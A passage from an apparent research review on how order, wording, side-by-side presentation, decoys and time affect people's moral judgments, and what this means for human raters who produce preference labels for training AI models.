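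Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no significant difference between philosophers and the others in the size of any of these effects, but they could have missed a moderate difference. Suppose that reversing the order raises the share of non-philosophers who rate two cases alike from 35% to 60%. Judging by the statistical power they report, they would almost certainly have detected the difference between the groups if the share of philosophers rose only from 35% to 40%, but they could easily have missed it if that share rose to 50%. The results leaned slightly towards a smaller effect in philosophers (p = 0.08).

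With the disease question, by contrast, the wording effect was larger among philosophers, though the difference between the groups was again not significant. Everyone answered two questions of this type, one about a disease and one about a nuclear meltdown, with "saved" wording in one and "die" wording in the other. On the question they answered first, 79% of philosophers chose the risky programme under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording, a gap of 47 percentage points. The gap among non-philosophers was 40 points (83% and 43%).

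Both groups' choices were closer to an even split on the question they answered second. So philosophers who had just seen the opposite wording changed their answers, but no more than the other group did.

### Does it help to stop and think?

Schwitzgebel and Cushman assigned half of the participants to a reflection condition. They asked these participants to consider arguments for and against their initial view, and to think about how they would respond to variants of the case or to other ways of describing it. After reading each case, these participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and could then take as long as they liked.

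People in the reflection condition took longer, with a median time of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 seconds for people who had no special instructions. Reflection also changed some verdicts. They judged Drop more harshly, and 39% of them rated the two trolley cases alike, compared with 54% of the others. But the order of the cases and the choice between "saved" and "die" each affected their verdicts about as much as everyone else's, and this was true of philosophers as well.

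A minute and a half is short for philosophical work, so the result is weak evidence about views people reach over months, but it is a fair test of what a developer could ask of raters. A compulsory pause and a reminder to consider other wordings would roughly double the time per label and, on this evidence, would not reduce either effect much.

### Familiarity, claimed expertise and stable opinions

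At the end of the questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked people what they already knew. Among the philosophers, 77% were familiar with trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, 20% claimed expertise in them, and 40% said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment. For framing effects and loss aversion, the figures were 62%, 13% and 26%. None of these groups showed significantly smaller effects than the remaining philosophers.

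Philosophy professors who specialised in ethics were no less affected by order. Among them, 26% rated the two trolley cases alike when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of all other philosophers. The larger shift among specialists may be chance (p = 0.06), since there were only 99 of them and Schwitzgebel and Cushman made many such comparisons. With groups this small, the two researchers could reliably detect only large differences, so specialising could still reduce the order effect modestly.

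In a 2012 experiment, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after judging Switch before Push, but only 46% did after judging them in the opposite order. They seemed to be adjusting a general principle to fit verdicts that the order had partly produced. This result did not reappear in 2015, when 59% endorsed the doctrine after judging Switch first and 62% after judging it second, a small and non-significant difference in the opposite direction.

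Unlike in the original experiment, in 2015 the disease and meltdown questions came between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine, and half of the participants were told to reflect. Only 66 philosophers were in the condition closest to the original, too few for a useful comparison. Still, the evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts on cases is much stronger than the evidence that it changes their principles.

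One result suggested that the choice of cases can affect the principles people endorse. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether it is better or worse to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way when doing so helps several others. Of the philosophers who had judged Drop, 32% said the personal way was better, compared with 22% of those who had judged Push.

### The dispute over expertise

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini argues that experiments of this kind don't test what they are meant to test. A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years already has an answer and can sensibly repeat it. Order shouldn't affect someone who is only remembering an opinion, even if their intuitions are as unreliable as everyone else's. Rini therefore finds it surprising that philosophers showed any effect in the 2012 result, and thinks its meaning depends on why they did.

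Rini considers four reasons why the order of cases might affect philosophers' verdicts. Some participants may not have been real experts, or may have answered too carelessly to recognise the cases. Others may never have formed a view and gave one only because the questionnaire required it. Rini points to a survey of professional philosophers that offered a wider range of answers about the trolley problem, in which only 48% simply accepted switching or not switching. Some may also have views that change from one occasion to the next. Rini argues that even this threatens philosophy only if those philosophers believe their views are stable and rely on them in their work.

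Rini also stresses that only a minority shifted. For the doctrine of double effect, the figure is 42% of philosophers, based on comparing groups that saw both the trolley cases and the moral luck cases in different orders. As in the car sale case, though, a difference between groups gives only the minimum share who could have shifted.

Rini was writing about the 2012 experiment, and the 2015 one answers much of the objection. The effects persisted after a compulsory pause and appeared in people who said they knew the cases, so carelessness and unfamiliarity are poor explanations for them. The result for stable opinions is harder to interpret, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about stability only after people had judged the cases, and a professor may be reluctant to admit to having no settled view. Rini would prefer to question the same philosophers twice and ask how confident they were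 each time, which would show directly whether the views they rely on change.

Later experiments have mostly counted against the idea that philosophers are less affected. Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020), in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, tested whether extra options change the verdict on Push. Some people chose between pushing and doing nothing, while others also had four intermediate options. The extra options raised ratings for pushing, and specialists in moral philosophy were no less susceptible than laypeople.

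The best evidence that philosophers are less affected comes from *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, in which Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five framing effects. In one case, a man could make a noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Some people rated the claim that he should do it, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved", and others rated a version that ended with the fisherman being killed. The wording significantly affected laypeople but not philosophers. In a case modelled on the disease problem, however, it significantly affected both groups.

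An effect that is significant in one group but not in another doesn't establish that the groups differ. Across all five cases, the framing effect was somewhat smaller in philosophers, but the difference was not significant. Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledged that the shark result would not be significant after correcting for testing five cases, though they wrote in a reply that they were willing to bet it would replicate. They conclude that philosophers may have an advantage with some framings, but that nobody can tell which ones without testing.

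In the review *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, Horvath (2022) calls philosophers' supposed expertise in judging cases largely a myth. He compares them with chess players, who get quick and reliable feedback on thousands of positions. Even so, a 2008 experiment found order effects in chess masters, but not in grandmasters. Philosophers rarely find out whether a verdict was right, and their training doesn't teach them to notice how an earlier case has affected their judgment.

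### Hiring experts as raters

These experiments give a developer little reason to expect philosophers' labels to be free of order and wording effects. Selecting philosophers who claim expertise or settled opinions doesn't solve the problem either. Asking raters how confident they are in each verdict may work better. Rini cites a 2010 experiment by Jennifer Cole Wright in which order had less effect on the judgments laypeople were most confident about. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers only about their opinions in general, so their result doesn't contradict Wright's.

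Experts may still be worth hiring for other reasons. A lawyer or doctor is more likely to notice when an answer about euthanasia misstates the law or the effects of a drug. People in these fields also often learn whether they were right, as chess players do. But experience of high-stakes decisions is not enough by itself to prevent framing effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2014 experiment in which intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects on the disease problem than college students did.

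Replacing lay raters with philosophers could also shift the average verdict. In the 2015 experiment, philosophers were somewhat less likely than other academics to choose the risky programme under either wording, and they judged Push and Switch a little less harshly. A developer who made this change would therefore get slightly different labels, but the order effect would be about the same size.

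Philosophers seldom judge one case straight after another outside the laboratory, so these experiments are a poor imitation of their work. The setting is fairly realistic for raters, who judge cases this way for hours at a time. But the participants rated actions or chose between programmes, and none chose the better of two written answers. Until someone tests experts on that task, developers have good reason to vary the order of prompts for expert raters as well as for other raters.

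## Does judging two options side by side steady the verdict?

Most of the experiments on order asked people about one case at a time. A rater who compares two answers sees both on one screen, under the same prompt and after the same earlier cases, which might make the verdict steadier. People who see two moral cases together do judge them more consistently, but they also give some features more weight than they would if they saw each case alone, and this can change which case they favour.

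### Why a comparison might help

A rating depends on what the person is comparing the act with, just as a dog can be big for a house pet but small for a mammal. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (2026) reports nine experiments on this problem. On ordinary labelled scales, people seemed to judge a humiliating prank to be at least as immoral as a war crime involving murder, presumably because they were comparing the prank with other pranks and the war crime with other war crimes. This result disappeared when the experimenters gave people an explicit benchmark to judge each act against. When two options appear side by side, each can serve as a benchmark for the other.

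Seeing two cases together can also make an inconsistency easier to spot. Veronika Luptakova, Alex Voorhoeve and Matteo Galizzi tested this in *Fallible but improvable*, presented in July 2026 at the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology conference. The 1,313 participants judged the five pairs of equivalent cases one case at a time, then judged them all again. In the second round, one group again saw each case on its own screen, while another saw the two cases in each pair together. A third group also saw them together, after being shown their first answers and asked whether these were consistent.

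The team scored inconsistency by taking the difference between a person's two answers in each pair, from 0 to 5, and adding up the five differences. The average score began at a little over 5 out of 25 in every group. Individual scores fell by an average of 23% when people saw the cases separately again and 38% when they saw them together. The group averages fell by 28% and 42%, respectively. When a person's first two answers to a pair differed, they made them identical 38% of the time after seeing the cases separately again and 52% of the time after seeing them together.

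So more than half of the improvement came from answering again, and joint evaluation added another 15 percentage points. The prompt about consistency brought the reduction to 48%, but the extra ten points were not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Many inconsistencies remained, including some that people had openly recognised. People may also overlook their own inconsistencies. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two earlier experiments in which participants spotted inconsistencies more readily in other people's moral judgments than in their own.

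A lower inconsistency score doesn't mean the second set of verdicts was better, because someone can make two answers agree by changing the one that was right.

### Numbers count for more side by side

The usual explanation for differences between separate and joint evaluation comes from the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee, who argued that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Lemli and Landy (2025) apply this idea to cancer care in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*. Pain is easy to recognise as a drawback of a treatment, but a survival rate of, say, 62% is harder to judge until it appears next to one of 55%. Joint evaluation therefore tends to shift weight towards numbers and away from features that provoke an immediate reaction.

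Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, found this pattern in judgments about killing. Across six studies with 719 participants, they compared killing a person directly to save many others with killing a person indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save only a few. People rated the direct killing as morally worse when they judged the actions separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they judged the two together. The reversal appeared whether different people or the same people did the two tasks.

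An earlier poster by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, reported preliminary results from 305 people who judged six pairs of stories. The direct killing involved "heinous violence" and saved 100 people, while the indirect killing saved five. Higher ratings meant the action was judged more right.

| | Direct killing, saves 100 | Indirect killing, saves 5 | Difference |
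|---|---|---|---|
| Judged separately | 0.13 | 1.32 | −1.19 |
| Judged together | 0.59 | 0.50 | +0.09 |

The change in the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.010), but the final difference of 0.09 is tiny compared with a standard deviation of nearly 3. In these early data, people who saw the two actions together rated them about equally right and did not clearly prefer the direct killing. Most of the change came from the indirect killing, whose rating fell by 0.82 points when it appeared beside an action that saved 20 times as many people. The direct killing's rating rose by 0.46 points.

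Lemli and Landy's own experiments used questions closer to those people ask AI assistants. In three studies, 500 people without medical training judged how ethical it was to fund cancer treatments. In each pair, one treatment gave patients a better chance of survival and the other caused less suffering. People put more weight on survival when they saw both treatments together than when they saw one after the other. Lemli and Landy expect a larger difference with fully separate evaluation, because someone judging the second treatment in a sequence can still compare it with the first.

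The extra weight on numbers is sometimes an improvement. Lemli and Landy describe experiments by Arvid Erlandsson on programmes that helped different groups of people. The number of people a programme helped made little difference to participants' ratings when they saw one programme at a time, but when they saw two together, they rated the one that saved more lives higher. Ignoring how many people a programme saves would be hard to defend. In the cancer experiments, however, the moral question is how to weigh survival against suffering, and the way the experimenter displays the treatments partly determines participants' answers.

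### Two trolley cases at once

Joint evaluation can also change which moral principle people apply. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2017) combined the Switch and Drop cases into a single emergency. There was time to pull only one lever, either to divert the train and save three people on one track or to drop the man and save five on another. Some participants faced this combined problem, while others faced only one half of it.

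The table shows answers from an experiment with 300 people and from two versions of a second experiment, which together had about 500 people after exclusions.

| Question | Switch alone: divert | Drop alone: drop | Together: divert | Together: drop | Together: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What would you do?" (first experiment) | 75.5% | 41% | 18.1% | 45% | 37.2% |
| "What would you do?" (second experiment) | 87.5% | 41.4% | 23% | 42.5% | 34.5% |
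| "What should you do?" (second experiment) | 73% | 38.4% | 19% | 45.6% | 35.6% |

Much of the fall from 75.5% to 18.1% doesn't require anyone to change their mind. In the combined problem, diverting the train means leaving five people on the other track to die. Someone who would act in either case alone can therefore choose to drop the man without contradicting themselves, since that saves more lives.

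In the first experiment, at least 16% of people seem to have abandoned the option they would have chosen with stable views, allowing for some sampling error. When people judged the cases separately, 75.5% would divert the train and 41% would drop the man. At most 41% would therefore do both, which leaves at least 34.5% who would divert the train but not drop the man. If these people kept to their views, they would divert the train in the combined problem too, but only 18.1% of participants did. The same calculation gives minimums of 23% and 16% for the two versions of the second experiment. Most of the people who changed in the first experiment apparently chose to do nothing, since the share who took neither action rose from 24.5% for Switch alone to 37.2% in the combined problem.

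Barak-Corren and colleagues attribute this to which principles people can put into words. "Save the most lives" favours dropping the man, and "never cause harm" favours doing nothing. Only the doctrine of double effect favours diverting the train, and earlier research found that few people could state it when asked to justify their verdicts. If people who face both cases look for a rule they can state, they will tend to split between the other two options. The team warns that joint evaluation might therefore polarise moral judgment. People's verdicts may fit a simple rule better, but anyone who accepts double effect would say those people had lost sight of a real moral difference.

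The second experiment also tested what people choose when they can no longer refuse both actions. Participants were asked to choose again as if their first choice were unavailable. Of the 62 people who had chosen to do nothing, 37 then chose to drop the man and 20 chose to divert the train. Counting these second choices, about two-thirds of participants favoured Drop over Switch.

Similarly, when a rater must pick the better of two answers, the label records a preference even if the rater finds both unacceptable.

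In a third experiment, 330 people judged how moral each action would be. When people rated the actions separately, diverting the train averaged 6.0 on a ten-point scale and dropping the man averaged 5.0. When people compared the two directly, on a scale from −5 to 5, they favoured dropping the man by an average of 0.45. The confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.87, so the reversal was probably real but may have been very small.

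### Choosing, rating and filling in a number

Even when people see both options side by side, their verdict depends on what they are asked to do with them. In a *choice* task, they pick one. In a *rating* task, they score each. In a *matching* task, the experimenter leaves out a number, and people fill in the value that would make the two options equally good.

Suppose someone has to say how many lives a direct killing would have to save to be as right as an indirect killing that saves five. If they write 40, we can infer that they would favour a direct killing that saves 100 over the indirect one, and if they write 500, that they would favour the indirect one. Someone with a settled view should reach the same verdict whether they choose between the two killings or match them by giving a number.

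Landy and colleagues found that people favoured the direct killing more often in matching than in choice or rating, even when the same people did both tasks. In the poster's preliminary figures, people favoured it in 60% of pairs when choosing and 92% when matching. In a separate comparison, the figures were 53% for rating and 93% for matching. Students who came to the laboratory twice, about two weeks apart, favoured it 53% of the time in choice or rating and 86% of the time in matching.

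The majority was on the same side in each task, but its size matters when a developer turns answers into scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% majority gives a score difference of 0.41, and a 92% majority gives a difference of 2.44, six times as large.

Some of the difference may come from the matching task itself. Filling in a number draws people's attention to the numbers and forces them to decide how many lives would make up for the violence. Someone who thinks no number of lives could do so can't answer honestly unless the experimenter lets them say so. Matching is therefore not a neutral standard for judging whether people chose correctly. The tendency to switch was somewhat stronger in people who said they trusted their intuitions (a correlation of 0.24 in the poster).

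Choice and rating gave nearly the same results in these experiments, but they differed in a study of punishment. In *Noticing negligence or noticing numbers*, Vazquez, Lemli and colleagues (2026) asked who deserved the harsher punishment when one person had been more careless but another had done more harm. For example, one driver might have drunk more but hit only a parked car, while another had drunk less but hit a pedestrian. The researchers also varied which feature they gave as a number, so some participants read that a driver "drank eight beers" and others read that the driver "was extremely drunk".

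In the matching task, people's preferences followed whichever feature appeared as a number. In the choice task they followed the outcome, and in the rating task they depended more on how negligent each person had been. Vazquez and colleagues describe these as their most consistent findings, though support for their explanations was mixed overall. Some of the groups may have been small, since one of the two studies in an earlier poster, *Noticing Numbers or Noticing Negligence* (2024), divided 91 people among the three tasks.

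The difference between choice and rating matters most for preference labels because a label is a choice. If the result holds for written answers, the same raters would give more weight to outcomes when choosing between answers about blame and punishment, and more weight to carelessness when scoring them. Lemli and Landy had suggested that earlier differences between choice and rating arose because people usually chose between options side by side but rated them one at a time. That may not be the whole explanation, but a developer who switches between choice and rating could still change which moral considerations the labels reflect.

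### Adding a third option

A choice between two options can also depend on a third that hardly anyone picks. Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer found that people rated pushing the man off the footbridge higher when they had extra options. In *Ethical choice reversals*, Hao and Lewis (2024) always showed three options and changed only the third, to separate the effect of having more options from the effect of what they contain.

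In one problem, people chose among three rescue plans after a hurricane. Plan A had a 40% chance of saving 25 people, and Plan B had a 30% chance of saving 33. In one version, the third plan had a 40% chance of saving 22 people, so it was worse than A but not clearly worse than B. In another, it had a 25% chance of saving 33 people, so it was worse than B but not clearly worse than A. A third option of this kind is called a *decoy*. People choose A more often when the decoy is a worse version of A, and B more often when it is a worse version of B, even though the decoy should make no difference to a choice between A and B. Psychologists call this the *attraction effect*.

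In the rescue experiment, 51 students each judged ten pairs of problems that differed only in the decoy. Most of their choices between A and B stayed the same. When a choice changed, it usually moved towards the plan that the decoy made look better. This was true of 84% of the reversals with decoys that were worse on one feature, but only 33% with decoys that were worse than both plans.

Hao and Lewis then used a wider range of problems, such as which prisoner to release from an overcrowded jail, or whether to buy a cheaper laptop from a company that treats its workers badly. In an experiment, 475 people saw the two versions of each problem on different days. When the decoy was worse on one feature, choices shifted in the direction it favored in 22% of pairs and in the opposite direction in 15%. Leaving aside the people who chose the decoy, the group result moved by only seven percentage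 points, although choices reversed in 37% of pairs. Decoys that were worse on both features had no overall effect, since 23% of pairs moved each way.

When another 456 people saw both versions in one session, about 10% of choices followed the decoy and 5% went the other way. These people may have remembered their first answers. Warning some of them about options plainly worse than another made no difference.

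The effect also varied between scenarios. The laptop problem and a similar one about boots showed no attraction effect in the earlier experiment, but both showed a strong one after Hao and Lewis increased the price differences. People also disagreed about some features, such as which motives for robbery were more forgivable, so an option meant as a decoy was a reasonable choice for some. A simulation that included such disagreements reproduced part of the variation.

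Hao and Lewis think the attraction effect may be rational. If someone can't tell whether A or B is better, the fact that A clearly beats another option is some evidence for A, and a person with limited time may do well to use it. In a version with gambles for money, people who more often followed the decoys chose bets with slightly higher expected winnings, but this relationship did not appear for rescue plans.

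If a developer shows raters several answers at once and then splits the ranking into pairs, the recorded preference between A and B may depend on the other answers shown. Showing raters only two answers avoids this effect.

### What a pair of answers holds constant

The experiments on joint evaluation compared moral cases or actions, whereas a rater compares two written answers to one prompt. This affects which shifts the side-by-side format can remove. Suppose that the wording of the prompt, the previous case or the rater's mood adds *s* to the score the rater would give Answer A and *t* to the score they would give Answer B. If the scores would otherwise be *a* and *b*, the choice depends on

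(*a* + *s*) − (*b* + *t*) = (*a* − *b*) + (*s* − *t*)

If *s* and *t* are equal, they cancel out. A rater in a harsh mood who takes a point off everything will still pick the same answer, and so will one who uses only the bottom half of a scale. A developer who asks for separate scores has to correct for these differences.

But a shift that favours one answer over the other stays in the label. The clearest example is the disease question, where participants saw both programmes together and chose between them, yet the wording still had a large effect. The "saved" wording makes the certain programme more attractive relative to the gamble, so *s* and *t* are different. Comparing the programmes under one wording does not correct this.

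The gain in consistency that Luptakova, Voorhoeve and Galizzi found doesn't carry over directly to preference labels. Their participants saw two equivalent cases on the same screen and could notice that their verdicts differed, but a rater sees two answers to only one version of a prompt. To get a similar benefit, the developer would have to show the rater two equivalent versions of the prompt and let them reconsider their choices.

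Side-by-side comparison also makes the judgment of each answer depend on the answer next to it. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score, whatever it appears beside, but in Landy and colleagues' preliminary data, the rating of the indirect killing fell by 0.82 points when people saw it beside the direct one. In written answers, length, the number of reasons and any figures quoted may be easier to compare than tact and fairness.

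The effect could be smaller for AI answers than for moral cases, because both answers usually concern the same facts and often present no contrast as stark as five lives against 100. But suppose a user asks which of two cancer treatments a hospital should fund, and one answer stresses survival rates while the other stresses pain. The rater then faces nearly the same comparison as Lemli and Landy's participants. Based on their evidence, raters would probably favour survival more when judging the answers side by side than when judging them separately.

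## How often do people reverse the same moral choice when asked again?

When researchers repeat moral questions after a few days, people usually give the same verdict. On dilemmas like the trolley problem, they reverse it about one time in seven. They may do so more often when choosing between two patients who both have a strong claim. A rater shown the same two answers twice might likewise prefer the one about survival rates today and the one about pain next week.

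### The same dilemmas a week later

Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, tested 122 adults in two sessions at least eight days apart. Participants answered yes or no to whether five actions in *sacrificial dilemmas*, a category that includes the trolley problem, were appropriate. Each person's average answers in the two sessions had a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same position relative to everyone else. In two further experiments, 130 and 327 people made 32 judgments across eight contexts known to affect how readily people accept such sacrifices. People again kept their relative positions, and their combined judgments were almost perfectly consistent.

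These results are compatible with large framing effects, because a correlation reflects only people's positions relative to one another. If everyone became a point harsher in the second session, the correlation would not change. Averages can also hide reversals. Someone who approves of two sacrifices out of five in both sessions has the same average each time, even if they approve of a different two.

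Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore counted reversals directly. In the first two waves of their study, 288 people judged the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") through 4 ("neither") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). The researchers changed the characters' names so people would be less likely to remember the stories.

Of the ratings, 49% changed. On average, 14% of people reversed their verdict, moving from one side of the midpoint to the other, and another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. The reversals averaged 3.6 points, so they were not just small movements around the midpoint.

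The reversal rate ranged from 8% for a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs to 20% for someone who could divert poisonous gas from five workers towards one. It was 10% for pushing a man off the footbridge. Diverting the gas has the same structure as Switch, the trolley case most sensitive to order, so the verdicts that shift most with presentation may also be among the least stable over time.

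Reversals were common, but most participants who reversed any verdict reversed only one. Of all participants, 46% never reversed a verdict, 33% reversed one, and about 21% reversed two or more. Removing a few erratic raters would therefore leave many of the reversals in the data.

In the experiment by Luptakova, Voorhoeve and Galizzi, people answered 62% of equivalent pairs differently. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated the same case, people changed 49% of their answers, and the average change across all answers was about one point, as it was for the equivalent pairs. The comparison is rough because the scales and the time between answers were different, but much of the inconsistency between equivalent cases could have appeared without any change of wording.

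### Did people change their minds for a reason?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that changed verdicts generally did not last, though they usually should if people change them after thinking the choice over. They ran a third wave, again about a week later, which 241 people completed. The reversal rate was slightly lower this time, at 12%, but the odds of reversing between the second and third waves were about five times as high for people who had already reversed between the first and second.

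That conclusion is a little too strong. If a person's verdicts were independent, like tosses of a weighted coin, and the first two differed, the third would be equally likely to match either. People would then undo half of their reversals a week later, or slightly fewer because of the neutral option. If every reversal were a lasting change of mind, they would undo almost none. The published odds and overall rates imply that people undid roughly a third. Most reversals therefore look like wavering, but a sizeable minority could have been lasting changes of mind.

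Participants' own accounts also suggest that only a minority of the reversals happened for a reason. Nearly half (46.5%) had thought about or discussed a dilemma between sessions, but only 16% reported changing their mind as a result. Those people accounted for 19% of the reversals between the first two waves. This is weak evidence, since people often misremember why they changed a judgment. Three tests of reflective or open-minded thinking hardly predicted who would reverse, although one was not very reliable.

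Sacrificial dilemmas are hard by design, so verdicts about them might be unusually unstable. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared the same dilemmas with general statements, such as that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. The data on the statements came from 127 people in an earlier study. Depending on the type of statement, the average reversal rate was 13% to 20% after two and a half years and 10% to 15% over the following year.

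Rehren concludes that dilemmas are not unusual in this respect. But people reversed their verdicts on dilemmas about as often after a week as they reversed their views on the statements after a year or more, so verdicts on dilemmas may well be less stable over equal periods. Alternatively, most reversals may come from wavering that is similar after a week or a year. The results for the statements fit this second explanation fairly well, since reversals were only a little more common after two and a half years than after one.

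Luttrell and Togans (2021) followed people's attitudes to 19 topics in five studies and found that attitudes were more stable when people saw them as more closely based on morality. This held after they accounted for certainty, importance and knowledge, though the strength of the effect varied by topic. A rater with strong moral convictions about euthanasia may therefore label that subject more consistently than one without them. But an attitude to a topic is much more general than a verdict on a case, so someone can firmly favour euthanasia and still waver over which of two answers about it is fairer.

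### Choosing between kidney patients

In the dilemmas, people judge whether someone should act, whereas a preference label records a choice between two options. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) studied repeated choices between two options in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, using the kidney question that Keswani and colleagues later put to more people. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared in every session.

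The team analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. The second study showed each repeated pair twice per session. Three of these pairs were easy, with more than 99% of choices going to the same patient, and people gave their usual answer to them at least 99% of the time. The table gives the results for the other three pairs, which were controversial.

| Controversial pair | Choices for the more popular patient | Response stability | Average time for usual answers | Average time for less usual answers |
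|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63.2% | 85.8% | 10.0 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| Second | 52.9% | 86.4% | 9.1 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| Third | 71.9% | 87.9% | 9.1 seconds | 12.4 seconds |

In the second pair, one patient was underweight, had an elderly dependant and would gain ten years of life from the transplant. The other was obese and had no dependants but would gain twenty years. The choices split almost evenly, mostly because different people had fairly steady but opposite preferences. Response stability was 86%, and it would have been around 60% if everyone had chosen by tossing a coin.

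Carelessness doesn't explain the instability well. The same people gave almost perfectly stable answers on the easy pairs, and they took longer to give their less usual answers than their usual ones. When a pop-up window prompted them to confirm each choice, they changed it less than 2% of the time.

People's answers were more stable when the two patients were further apart in their own ranking. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to score the patients for each participant, and in the controversial pairs, people with a larger gap between the two scores had more stable answers (a correlation of 0.43). The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the instability, because people were 99% stable on one easy pair in which the patients differed on all five features, just as they did in the controversial pairs.

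Close pairs are more useful for learning how a participant weighs one feature against another, but answers are also least stable on these pairs. If one patient is better on every feature the participant cares about, the choice gives little information about those weights. A participant may also be indifferent between two patients and pick either one, so their choices vary even though their view stays the same.

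### What an instability of 12% means

Researchers measure instability in two ways that give different numbers. *Response instability* is one minus response stability, so 88% stability means 12% instability. The *reversal rate* for the dilemmas is the share of people whose answers differ between two particular occasions.

Suppose someone gives the less usual answer 12% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others. Two of their answers will disagree if the first is usual and the second is not, or the other way round. The probability is

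2 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.21

so this person will disagree with themselves on about 21% of pairs of askings. In the other direction, a person with a 14% reversal rate gives the less usual answer only about 8% of the time.

If a group's average instability is 12%, a person's two answers to the same question can disagree between 12% and 21% of the time. The figure is 21% if everyone is equally unstable. It is 12% if 24% of people answer at random and the rest always answer the same way, because random answers disagree half of the time. Individuals in the study by Boerstler and colleagues ranged from 50% to 100% stable on the controversial pairs, so the true figure is probably in between. People may therefore reverse hard kidney choices more often than verdicts on dilemmas, but the difference is uncertain. The dilemmas also had a neutral option, and some people who chose it would probably have reversed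 their verdicts if it had not been available.

Response stability also overstates how consistent wavering people are, because the experimenter determines each person's usual answer from the same few responses. Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would give their more common answer about 66% of the time on average, not 50%.

The Bradley–Terry formula can handle this kind of instability. It converts an instability of 12% into a gap of two points between a person's scores for the two options, and more instability gives a smaller gap. That smaller gap is reasonable if the person finds the options nearly equal, but misleading if they wavered because they were tired.

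### More people, harder trade-offs

In the larger study by Keswani and colleagues, 404 people completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. They chose between patients who could differ on eight features, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. The results may understate instability in the general population, because most of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks left before completing three sessions.

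The 6–20% range for average instability covers pairs of different difficulty. In the two easiest pairs, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In two harder pairs, two features favoured each patient and the remaining four were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient. People were significantly less stable on the four harder pairs. The easiest two pairs and the last two all differed on all eight features, so conflict between features seems to matter more than the number of differences, as the smaller study also suggested.

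People who weighed the features more evenly also gave less stable answers, perhaps because they face more close calls. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session and measured how evenly the weight was spread across the features. Someone who looks only at life years gained would score low on this measure, and someone who balances life years against dependants, waiting time and criminal record would score higher.

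Part of this relationship could come from the method. The researchers inferred eight weights from just 60 choices. If someone answers partly at random, the fitted model will tend to give some weight to features they don't care about, so they appear to weigh more features than they do. The result for harder pairs doesn't have this weakness, because the team set the trade-offs in advance.

### Four groups, and how well a model predicts them

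A person can answer the six repeated pairs consistently while their priorities change across the other pairs. To detect this, Keswani and colleagues compared the models they had fitted to the same person's different sessions. They measured how often two of these models chose the same patient in 10,000 random pairs, corrected for chance agreement. They then grouped participants by the stability of their repeated answers and of their fitted models, splitting each measure near its median.

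| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Did the same, but started with a wider spread of weights |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Kept weighing many features, with little change |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Weighed the most features and kept changing their importance |

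Comparing models fitted to a person's separate sessions exaggerates how much the person changed, because a model fitted to one session is imprecise. Boerstler and colleagues measured this imprecision by generating artificial choices from a fixed rule. Models fitted to separate sessions of these choices agreed about 88% of the time, compared with about 80% for models of a real person's sessions. Real inconsistency therefore accounts for closer to 8 percentage points of the disagreement than the full 20.

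Models of different people agreed about 74% of the time, so people seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. The gap would probably have been larger with equal amounts of data, because the models compared between people were trained on all of each person's sessions and were therefore more precise.

Keswani and colleagues then tested whether instability makes people harder to predict. For each participant, they trained a small neural network based on the Bradley–Terry formula on 80% of the person's choices and tested it on the remaining 20%. On average, the networks made 16 more wrong predictions per 100 choices for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both, and 11 more than for the two groups that were unstable on only one measure.

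The team also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's choices, pooled. Its error rate was only 0.05 higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. But GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in all four groups, so the smaller gap doesn't show that it was more robust. A single model trained on everyone's choices can't learn how one person's priorities differ from other people's, so it presumably lost accuracy even on people whose priorities were steady.

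Higher error doesn't prove that a network learned the wrong priorities, because the choices used to test it are also unstable. If someone departs from their usual answer 12% of the time, a network that always predicts their usual answer will be wrong on 12% of their choices. To separate the two sources of error, researchers would have to ask each test question several times and compare the network's prediction with the person's most common answer.

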